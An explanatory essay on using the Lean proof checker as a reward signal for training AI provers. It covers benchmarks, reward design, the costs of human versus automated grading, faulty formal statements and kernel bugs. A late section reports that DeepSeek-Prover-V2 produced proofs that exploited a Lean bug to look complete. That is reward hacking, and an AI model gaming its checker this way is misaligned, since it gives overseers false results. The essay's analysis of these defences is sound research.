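In August 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* solved all 672 PutnamBench problems. Per problem, it averaged 924 lines of proof and 2,538 calls to Lean. By the end of September, five provers on the PutnamBench leaderboard had reported solving every problem, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). Harder tests now use research mathematics. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* collects theorems that usually have a known informal proof but are difficult to prove in Lean. In November 2026, Axiom Prover led with 264 solved problems, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in geometry and the existence of Milnor's exotic seven-dimensional sphere.

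It is harder to tell how much of this progress comes from Lean rewards. *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, January 2026) describes a system that solved every problem from the 2025 Putnam using general models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its developers did not fine-tune the models for Lean, although their original training may have included Lean. A high benchmark score can therefore come from general reasoning ability, long attempts, Lean's feedback during the attempt, or training on Lean's verdicts.

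Running the loop doesn't require a large budget, though. Kripner and Straka built NanoProof, a small open prover in AlphaProof's style, with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. It solves 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems within 16 tries. Lean accepts proofs that contain useless steps, but NanoProof also tries to remove unnecessary tactics from the proofs it finds. In one run, it shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

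### When almost every attempt fails

A single verdict on a whole proof carries little information. An attempt with 19 good tactics and one bad one gets a reward of 0, the same as an attempt with no good tactics. Successes can also be rare. Suppose a proof needs 20 tactics and the policy gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently. About 12% of its attempts will succeed. If the probability is 0.7, only about 0.08% will, and a group of 32 attempts will contain no success about 97% of the time. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so a group in which every reward is 0 provides no training signal.

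This is the sparse-reward problem. AlphaProof reduces it by checking tactics during the search, choosing statements of suitable difficulty and training on easier variants. Other researchers have kept the simpler method, in which the model writes whole proofs, and changed the reward. Two of these changes address different weaknesses of the 0-or-1 verdict, which gives common and rare proofs the same reward and doesn't show where a failed proof went wrong.

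### Rewarding rare proofs

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (He et al.) asked whether GRPO teaches a prover to solve new problems or just makes it more consistent on those it could already solve. They measured this with pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. For a problem that the model has probability p of solving on each attempt, the expected pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

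The effect of raising p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, by a fifth depends on where p starts. If p goes from 50% to 60%, pass@1 rises by ten points, but pass@512 was already almost 100%. If p starts at 1 in 512, pass@1 hardly changes, while pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Training therefore has to make rare successes more common if the model is to solve more problems when given many attempts.

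In one experiment, researchers used standard GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with moderate skill in Lean, on about 9,600 statements, with 32 attempts at each. They took nearly all the statements from a collection of machine translations and kept only those for which an earlier search, which used a great deal of compute, had found a proof. On 200 held-out theorems, GRPO clearly improved pass@1 to pass@16, but the gain shrank as the number of attempts grew, and at the largest numbers the trained model did worse than the original. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model concentrates on solutions it already favoured.

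To find out why, He and colleagues took the correct proofs from the first 800 training problems and ranked them by how likely the original model was to write them. GRPO had usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs, but almost never that of the least likely. All of these proofs were correct, so the checker didn't cause the difference. GRPO's formula doesn't favour likely proofs either, and the team suspects that the bias comes from how the optimizer carries out the updates.

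Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, gives less credit to a correct proof that the model already finds likely:

r_i = R(x, y_i) × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank_i) / G)

Here G is the number of attempts, and rank_i is the attempt's position when the group is sorted by probability, starting from 0 for the most likely. Wrong proofs still get 0. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, the most likely and the least likely. Under the ordinary reward, both have an advantage of +1.73. Under the new one, their rewards are 0.75 and 0.97, which gives advantages of +1.42 and +2.00. When all eight attempts succeed, the ranks would make their rewards differ even though there is nothing to correct, so the team still skips such groups.

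They also found that taking more than one training step on each batch of attempts helps. GRPO limits how far a single batch can raise an attempt's probability. The likely proofs reach that limit first, so later steps raise the probability of the rare ones. The table shows how many training problems each version solved in 32 attempts. Each problem appeared only once in training, so the model had not trained on it before attempting it.

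| Training | Solved out of 9,600 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,707 | |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 | +153 |
| GRPO, two steps per batch | 8,008 | +301 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one step per batch | 8,023 | +316 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two steps per batch | 8,065 | +358 |

The last three versions also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. By itself, that penalty stopped pass@N from getting worse but did little to improve it. With the full recipe, the gain over the untrained model is more than twice that of standard GRPO, but pass@1 and pass@2 are slightly lower.

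The advantage looks smaller against the version of the same prover that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. After training on a larger and harder set of 11,000 theorems, He and colleagues' model reached 88.8% on the held-out theorems with 128 attempts, compared with 87.5% for DeepSeek's. On miniF2F it scored slightly lower, at 50.6% against 51.2%. The model writes short proofs without reasoning at length first, and the team leaves open whether the same bias affects models that do reason at length.

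### Rewarding single tactics

Kim and Yun, at the Korean university KAIST, use more of what Lean reports. When Lean processes a failed proof, it shows which tactics produced errors. Kim and Yun turn this into a score for each tactic:

- 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error
- −0.1 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

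Everything after the first error gets the lower score because the model wrote it on top of an invalid beginning.

The method then subtracts the group's average success rate from each tactic's score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token usually begins the tactic's name, such as `use` or `omega`, so it is where the model selects a type of step.

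Kim and Yun sample four attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, each failed attempt has an ordinary advantage of −0.58. The first token of a tactic before the error gets −0.58 − 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.88, and the first token of a tactic from the error onwards gets −0.93. Training therefore still discourages the sound beginning of a failed proof, only slightly less than the rest. If all four attempts fail, ordinary GRPO provides no signal, but the tactic scores of −0.05 and −0.1 remain. The model can learn from these scores what to avoid, but it has no working proof to learn from.

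The even-number example shows a limit of these labels. The mistake in the failed proof was `use m + m`, on the third line, but Lean reported the error at `omega`. Kim and Yun's rule would score `omega` more harshly than the mistaken line, even though `omega` was the right tactic for the arithmetic. A competent human labeller would blame the third line. A tactic that Lean accepts in the current state may still not lead towards a proof.

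The team tested the method by training two 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 problems. The table gives the results for STP-Lean, the stronger of the two on most of the tests. ProofNet is a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

| Training of STP-Lean | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
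| Whole-proof reward only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Whole-proof and tactic rewards | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

Tactic rewards help in three of the four columns, but the improvements are small. On the 244 test problems of miniF2F, the gain of 1.3 points over ordinary GRPO at 64 attempts is about three problems, and the reported standard deviations are mostly between 0.3 and 1 point. The second prover, a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, also gained 0.4 to 1 point over ordinary GRPO. The effect is consistent in direction, but its size is still uncertain.

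The two rewards work better together. With tactic rewards alone, STP-Lean solved 56.8% of miniF2F at 64 attempts, almost the same as with no training, compared with 59.2% for the combined method. The combined result fell to 58.2% without the rule about the first error, and to 57.8% when the team spread each tactic's score over all its tokens.

Kim and Yun couldn't compare Lean's labels with a reward model trained on human step labels, because they knew of no dataset of such labels for Lean proofs. Their provers also write only formal proofs, without reasoning in ordinary language first. When a model reasons at length before writing Lean, the checker can score the proof and its tactics but not the informal reasoning that led to them.

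## Is an automated check cheaper than a human label?

An automated check usually costs far less than a human label when a model attempts the same problem many times. Each check costs a fraction of a cent, but someone first has to make the problem checkable, which can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Human labelling needs less preparation, but the cost per label stays about the same however many are collected.

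Let F be the cost of making one problem checkable, m the machine cost per check and h the human cost per label. For N attempts at the problem, the checker costs F + mN and people cost hN. The checker is therefore cheaper once

N > F / (h − m)

### The price of a human label

How long annotators take depends heavily on what they have to produce. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ProofVerifier* that four undergraduates took about 90 hours to mark 864 competition proofs as correct or incorrect. That is about six minutes per proof, including the time of two readers and of a third when the first two disagreed.

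University-level proofs took longer to grade. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 model-written proofs, or about 45 minutes per proof. For each proof they gave a score, a justification and a marked-up copy showing the errors, and two experts graded each problem where possible. Labeling solutions step by step took longest. Pandit and colleagues report 500 hours for Hard2Verify, including three rounds of review, which comes to 2.5 hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step.

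*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) cites pay of about $100 an hour for the specialists who wrote and validated a set of very hard science questions, and about $15 an hour for crowdworkers answering short multiple-choice items. The table uses $100 an hour throughout, which is probably too high for undergraduates. At $15 an hour, an undergraduate's label would cost $1.56.

| Project | What people produced | Time per solution | Cost at $100 an hour |
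|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Correct or incorrect | 6 minutes | $10 |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Score, reasons and marked errors | 45 minutes | $75 |
| Pandit and colleagues | A label on every step, with reviews | 2.5 hours | $250 |

### The price of a Lean check

Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, timed Lean on model-written proofs. Running in parallel on a 64-core machine, 64 Lean workers handled 78,074 requests in 26 hours, or 0.835 per second. Each check took about 77 seconds of one worker's time. At an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour, a check costs about a tenth of a cent. On a different collection of 10,000 proofs, the average was about 11 seconds.

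During training, idle GPUs cost more than running the checker. Milikic and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter prover on eight H100 GPUs, and every training step produced 1,024 attempts. Lean took about 420 seconds to score them, 40% of the step, and the GPUs could not continue until it finished. If a GPU costs $3 an hour (another assumption), the idle time costs $2.80 per step, while Lean's processor time costs about $0.37. Together, these put m at about $0.003 per attempt.

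At the rate that Yang and colleagues report, human graders would need about 107 hours for one such batch.

### The price of a checkable problem

Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. A task consists of a prompt and a grader, such as a test suite. Several interviewees said a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Very complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

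Some tasks also need an environment, the software in which the model acts. Companies copy websites so models can practise using them, and SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, puts the price at about $20,000 per site. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so the cost per task is much lower. Most mathematics problems need no environment, which makes them cheaper to produce.

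Much of the money spent on automatically checked tasks pays for human work. Someone has to write the task and then revise the grader, often many times, until models stop finding ways to cheat it. The task also has to be the right difficulty, and several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If it never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and another person may have to try to solve it without seeing the answer to find out. Task writers also need supervision, partly to make sure they don't hand the work to a language model. Companies that used to sell mainly human labels now sell training tasks too. One of them is Turing, which supplied the annotators for Hard2Verify.

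These are selling prices, so they include the vendors' profit. A laboratory that wants exclusive use of a task pays four or five times as much. Total spending can be large. Barber and Denain cite a news report that, as of September 2025, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

For Lean, the equivalent of a task is a formal statement, which machines can now write very cheaply. AlphaProof's translator produced 80 million of them in about 100,000 TPU-days, or less than two TPU-minutes each. At an assumed $2 per TPU-hour, that is about six cents per statement. Many of the translations were wrong, which mattered little for training. But if the aim is to prove a particular theorem, someone has to read the statement and confirm that it matches the theorem.

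That reading is usually quick for an expert, but not always. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives two extreme examples in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions for the classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully.

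### The break-even for one problem

If making one university-level proof problem checkable costs $2,000, the top of the usual range, then with h at $75 and m at $0.003, the break-even is 2,000 / 74.997, or about 27 attempts. The $2,000 figure is cautious because the range covers many kinds of tasks, and mathematics is among the cheaper ones.

If the model attempts the problem only 16 times, human labels are cheaper, at $1,200. But laboratories tend to reuse their tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, an essay by a company that sells such tasks, assumes 64 attempts in each training run and five runs over a task's life. For those 320 attempts, human labels would cost $24,000 and the checker $2,001.

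The result depends mostly on how expensive the labels are:

| Human label | Break-even if set-up costs $200 | Break-even if set-up costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.56 (six minutes at $15 an hour) | 128 attempts | 1,282 attempts |
| $10 (six minutes at $100 an hour) | 19 | 192 |
| $75 (45 minutes at $100 an hour) | 3 | 27 |
| $250 (2.5 hours at $100 an hour) | 1 | 8 |

With 320 attempts, the checker is cheaper than human labels in every case but one. The exception is cheap undergraduate labels, which would cost $500 in total, a quarter of the price of a $2,000 task. The machine cost m barely affects these totals because it is at most 0.2% of the cost of a label. Making automated signals cheaper therefore depends on reducing F.

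The formula leaves out the cost of preparing for human labelling, so it understates what human labels cost. Gonzalez and colleagues had language models draft a marking scheme for each problem, which experts then revised repeatedly. Pandit and colleagues ran a pilot study before the main work. If preparing the human graders costs F_h per problem, the break-even falls to (F − F_h) / (h − m).

The saving also matters less when the attempts themselves are expensive. Mechanize assumes that an attempt at a long agentic task uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50, so a $10 label would slightly more than double the cost. An estimate on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is only 10 cents to $1 per attempt, though a reader replied that this was 10 or 100 times too low. Under the assumptions above, an attempt by the 8-billion-parameter prover that Milikic and colleagues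 trained costs about 0.7 cents, including the check and the model update. A $10 label would make it more than a thousand times as expensive.

### Faster checks that are sometimes wrong

The main burden of a Lean check during training is waiting time, so Milikic and colleagues tried to predict Lean's results with language models. They trained the models on 4.84 million Lean programs that Lean had already checked. Their evaluator has two stages. The first model quickly outputs true or false for a proof. If the output is true, a second model predicts the goals and error messages that Lean would produce, and the evaluator accepts the proof only if this model predicts no errors.

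The evaluator agreed with Lean on 87.8% of 68,932 attempts by other provers. It handled about 3.5 attempts per second on one GPU, 4.2 times the rate of the 64 Lean workers.

In training, the team ran Lean and the evaluator side by side. When the evaluator finished a batch, after about 90 seconds, they kept the verdicts Lean had already returned, about 43% of the total, and used the evaluator's predictions for the rest. This shortened a training step from 1,050 seconds to 720, about 31%. They also tried a simpler way to save the same amount of time, giving Lean only 13 seconds per proof instead of 60. The table shows the results on miniF2F after one pass through the training problems, with Lean alone checking the final proofs.

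| Reward during training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 32 attempts | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 72.8% | |
| Lean, up to 60 seconds per proof | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Lean plus predictions | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |
| Lean, up to 13 seconds per proof | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |

The shorter time limit measurably harmed the prover, but the predictions did not. Slow proofs are often correct. When the team gave 870 timed-out attempts ten minutes each, Lean finished checking 797 of them and accepted 58%. A strict time limit saves money but withholds rewards from correct proofs, and the evaluator can restore some of those rewards.

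The checker also rewards invalid proofs. Its false-positive rate on the prover's attempts rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250. The team's fastest model, which can judge 264 attempts per second, was accepting 99.6% of the invalid proofs by step 250 of a training run that used it.

The evaluator also has to be trained, which took 740 GPU-hours for its two models and the faster one. Each training step then saves 330 seconds on eight GPUs, or 0.73 GPU-hours, so it takes about 1,000 steps to recover that compute, not counting the work of collecting the data. A run of 250 steps would recover only a quarter of it, although the team has released the models for others to use. Laboratories with more processors may have less to gain. Milikic and colleagues note that one earlier prover used 640 processor cores for verification and another used thousands. But on their own system, going from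 64 workers to 96 raised the speed by less than 1%, because the slowest proofs determined how long each batch took.

### Cheaper labels

Human labels are getting cheaper too. Yang and colleagues wanted a large set of proofs with verdicts to train a model that judges proofs. They asked three language models for five verdicts on each proof and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. They then grouped the proofs by problem source, prompt and the model that wrote the proof. People checked a small sample from each group, about 2.5% by the last of three rounds, and the team discarded any group where people agreed with the language models too rarely. Of 30 groups, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%.

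The checking took less than 100 hours. Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling all 20,904 training examples by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours, more than twelve times as long. That comparison is rough. Their stated rate of 50 hours per thousand proofs gives 1,045 hours, and about 5,800 of the examples needed no new labelling because they were official solutions, student work that teachers had already graded, or deliberately worthless proofs. Labelling the remaining 15,076 at that rate would have taken about 750 hours, more than seven times as long as the checking. But when two people read each proof, the team measured a rate of 100 hours per thousand, which would make labelling take about fifteen times as long as the checking.

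At $100 an hour, the audit cost at most $10,000, or 66 cents for each of those 15,076 labels. Developers can train a reward model on one such set of labels and use it on any number of problems, whereas a thousand checkable tasks at $200 each would cost $200,000. The $10,000 leaves out the computing costs of the language models, but even with those added, human labelling could be cheaper when there are many different problems and few attempts at each. The reward model's verdicts are less accurate than automated checks, though, and the largest judge that Yang and colleagues trained was right about 82% of the time on proofs that people had labelled.

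Developers can also use an existing language model as the judge. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared three cheap open-weight models with two leading commercial ones on 200 olympiad solutions. Two of the cheap models agreed with human pass-or-fail grades about as well as the leading ones did, at between a quarter and a hundredth of the cost. Each judge still needed a correct proof and a marking scheme for every problem, which added a set-up cost. When Grayzel accepted only proofs that all three cheap models passed, human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs.

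### When the proof is not yet in Lean

A Lean check costs a fraction of a cent only if the model writes its proofs in Lean. If it writes ordinary mathematics, someone has to translate each whole proof into Lean, which can cost far more than the check.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the largest example so far. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that took other mathematicians months to verify. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 a team of Claude agents translated a simplified version of the proof into Lean in eleven days, using about six billion output tokens. Some earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project.

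The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times as many as Mathlib. When Buzzard tried to compile it on his own machine, he soon ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A full build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. That is about 563 core-hours, which would cost $28 at 5 cents per core-hour.

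Writing the formal proof cost much more than $28. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* prices the six billion tokens at $300,000, using the public rate for a comparable model. Anthropic's cost per token was probably lower, but the estimate excludes the failed attempts. Buzzard has a five-year grant of £1 million for a human-led formalization of the same theorem, although his project also aims to produce a library that people can read and reuse.

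Reinforcement learning can spread the cost of one formal statement over thousands of attempts. Here, the whole expense went into checking a single proof that mathematicians already believed. But smaller formalizations are becoming affordable. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

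A formal proof also needs maintenance, because new versions of Lean and Mathlib can break old code. According to Claude's assessment of the Fermat proof that Anthropic published, moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of those needed individual repair.

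## When is an automated verdict exact?

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, that proof establishes the formal statement, provided the kernel is sound. A sound kernel never accepts a proof of a false statement. The verdict answers the original question only if the formal statement also means what its author intended. Errors in formal statements are much more common than errors in the kernel.

### Three versions of Fermat's Last Theorem

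Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state slightly wrong in Lean, even though the statement is short. The first statement below repeats a mistake that Buzzard gives as an example on Xena. The second is correct, and the third contains a contradiction.

```lean
theorem fermat₁ (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

theorem fermat₂ (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) (pos : 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c) :
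    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

theorem fermat₃ (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) (small : n < 3) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) include 0, so `fermat₁` is false because it covers the case a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, where 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is still well-formed, so Lean compiles it, but no proof of it will compile. `fermat₂` rules out zero. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces a statement of this kind that Anthropic's agents proved.

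`fermat₃` applies only to numbers that are at least 3 and also less than 3. No such numbers exist, so the theorem has no counterexamples and is true for a reason unrelated to Fermat's Last Theorem. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. The tactic `omega` proves it in one line from the two contradictory hypotheses, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

In training, a false statement wastes attempts because every attempt gets a reward of 0. A worthless proof gets a reward of 1 when the statement is vacuous or much weaker than the theorem its author intended. AlphaProof got some use out of false statements by disproving them, but that doesn't help with statements that are true and too easy.

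Contradictory hypotheses are usually harder to spot than the ones in `fermat₃`. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a case from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work. The Lean version of an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integrals had one hypothesis that a list of zeros was complete and another about their order. A translation of the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics was judged faithful. Only a review of the proof showed that the two hypotheses could not both hold.

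After that case, the team added an automatic check for vacuous theorems. It first tries a few trivial proof methods on the statement. Then it replaces the conclusion in the finished proof with a meaningless placeholder and compiles the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, and the hypotheses probably contradict each other. The check would flag the one-line proof of `fermat₃` because `omega` needs only the two hypotheses. The team made its checks strict because it would rather flag a correct statement than miss a wrong one.

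### How common are faulty statements?

For errors in formal statements, Gupta and Joshi rely on *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five Lean benchmarks. The team wrote programs to check for common mistakes and ran them on 13 released versions of the benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in all. The programs returned 4,833 findings.

Most of the findings are warnings, so that number is easy to misread. Lean gives every arithmetic operation a value, even where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined. For example, 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. The statement "n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n" is therefore false in Lean, because the left side equals 1 when n is 0. The checkers warn about any division or subtraction that they can't prove is safe, but often it is safe. When a language model reviewed the warnings for one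 benchmark, it dismissed 35% of that benchmark's findings without losing any confirmed error.

Only 398 findings have a machine-checked certificate that something is wrong. The total also counts some problems several times, because seven of the 13 versions are variants of miniF2F. Separate figures for each benchmark are more informative.

| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|
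| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original version | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244–488 | 37–193 | 0–13 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

ProverBench is unusual because its files contain 199 cases in which something is assumed as an axiom or left as a placeholder. These cases appear to account for nearly all of its proven defects and half of the 398 proven defects overall. In FormalMath, the largest collection, proven defects affect at most 2.5% of the problems. The true share of faulty statements is probably higher, because a program can prove that a statement is false or vacuous but can't check whether it matches what the author meant.

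Some errors in meaning are obvious once someone points them out. One ProofNet problem, from a linear algebra textbook, concerns a finite-dimensional space, but the Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional". Another problem asks for an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but its formal statement covers only the inequality. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also report that Aristotle, an AI prover built by the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the Lean version of Problem 124 on Paul Erdős's list. Until then, nobody had noticed that the Lean version was weaker than the question Erdős intended.

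The team tested whether language models could find such errors, using 92 problems with known faults and asking about six types of error for each. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. It was much better at spotting missing conditions than wrong translations, which a reviewer can't spot without understanding what the Lean code means. Models like this can reduce how much a person has to read, but a person still has to check what they flag.

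The defects distort benchmark scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with proven faults. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable, but solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. On ProofNet, where many of the faulty statements were too weak, the provers' scores fell after correction. If a model such as Leanstral 1.5 solves every problem in its version of miniF2F, none of those statements is false, though some may still be easier than the problems they came from.

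### Buzzard's questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard wrote his Xena post for people who wanted to know what that code was worth. He proposes four questions to ask about any Lean project, especially an AI-written one:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one?
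4. Is the proof valid?

Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were unfinished. He has no reason to think that the remaining files would fail his tests, but many had not yet gone through them. A training set that labelled all 290 papers as "proved in Lean" would still mislabel about 13% of them, even if the kernel made no errors.

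For the other 252 or so, someone has to read the statement. That can mean reading two lines, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, or thousands of lines of definitions, as with the Hodge conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group belongs to a certain list. Its Lean version uses a library of AI-written code, and the file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines. Buzzard says the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them.

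This is decent evidence against a definition that describes the wrong group. The right group would then be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because a list that includes too much would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would still compile.

A formal theorem can also rest on assumptions from published papers that nobody has yet formalized. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with AI-written Lean code, describes an unusual test of such assumptions. The team gave a GPT-6 Astra agent several hours to attack the codebase, either by proving a stronger result than the team thought possible or by refuting one of the assumed results. The agent didn't prove the stronger result, but it found wrong claims in two of the published sources.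 The team then began replacing the assumptions with formal proofs. They point out that even a formal proof only shows that a result is true as they wrote it in Lean, which may differ from the intended meaning in the original paper.

A person needs to check only that the final statement and the definitions it uses match the mathematics, because the kernel checks that the steps lead to the final theorem. Asher compared Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with the papers it follows and found that many intermediate results differed from the published ones. Some, for example, covered only the special case the proof needed. None of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error.

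Programs can do most of the checking for the other three questions. For the third, someone writes the intended statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and a tool called comparator tests whether the project proves exactly that statement from the standard axioms. For the fourth, Lean exports the proof as plain data, which can't run any code, and several independent checkers recheck it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the AI-written proof passed all of these checks.

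The Lean Language Reference recommends this level of caution for proofs that may be malicious, including all AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. This covers everything a policy writes during training. For honest work by a person, the check marks in the editor are enough.

### What a sound kernel assumes

A kernel can be unsound because its logic is contradictory or because the program has a bug. Few people worry about the logic. Lean uses type theory, in which every expression has a type and a paradox such as "the set of all sets that don't contain themselves" can't be written down. Mathematicians usually work in set theory, with axioms known as ZFC. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that results can be translated between the two systems if ZFC is extended with axioms about very large infinite sets called inaccessible cardinals.

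Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, state that Lean's type theory is consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent. They also prove that, for a large class of statements about numbers and sets of numbers, the two systems prove exactly the same theorems. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean that a well-studied version of set theory is also inconsistent, which would matter far more than a wrong reward.

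Bugs are a more practical concern, and in 2026 people began to find more of them with the help of AI. On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found using GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug did not affect the recommended check with comparator.

A more serious case followed three days later, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. The disproof had no gaps marked `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but it was false and depended on a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction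 on 28 July, and that the developers had a fix ready one hour after he reported it. An ordinary proof would not have triggered the bug, which de Moura describes as a programming mistake that leaves the logic itself intact.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator gave no protection this time. More surprisingly, the false proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but the week-old copy that accepted the proof had a different one, which nanoda's developers had already fixed.

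Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that second checkers have not yet proved useful. He knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had missed, and the second checker failed here too. He considers storing full proofs so that other programs can recheck them a heavy burden with little benefit. De Moura replies that the false proof got through only because two programs had separate bugs, and that an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it.

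Both are right about the facts. Two independent checkers protect well against accidents, because two unrelated bugs will rarely affect the same honest proof. They protect less well against a search for an invalid proof that both will accept, and reinforcement learning is a kind of search. The August release of Lean fixed further soundness bugs, and the Lean Language Reference notes that some of them could also get past comparator unless the user ran an external checker as well.

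### Has a model ever exploited Lean?

A person working with an AI system produced the Collatz file. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. He works on Lean and has followed these bugs closely, so his experience is some evidence.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that could make an unfinished proof look complete, although the kernel had never checked it in the normal way. At least three of the proofs DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench. Nobody had asked the model to look for bugs. It is hard to say whether it was "trying" to exploit one, but training tends to produce this result when an error is rewarded. The bug was in the software around the kernel, and a reward function needs all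 of that software to work correctly.

A careful reward function can close many of these gaps. It should use a patched version of Lean, list the axioms behind each proof, and reject any proof that uses a nonstandard one. It should also forbid tactics that rely on Lean's compiler. For example, the tactic `native_decide` runs compiled code and accepts the result, so both the kernel and the whole compiler must be free of errors.

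### Verified checkers

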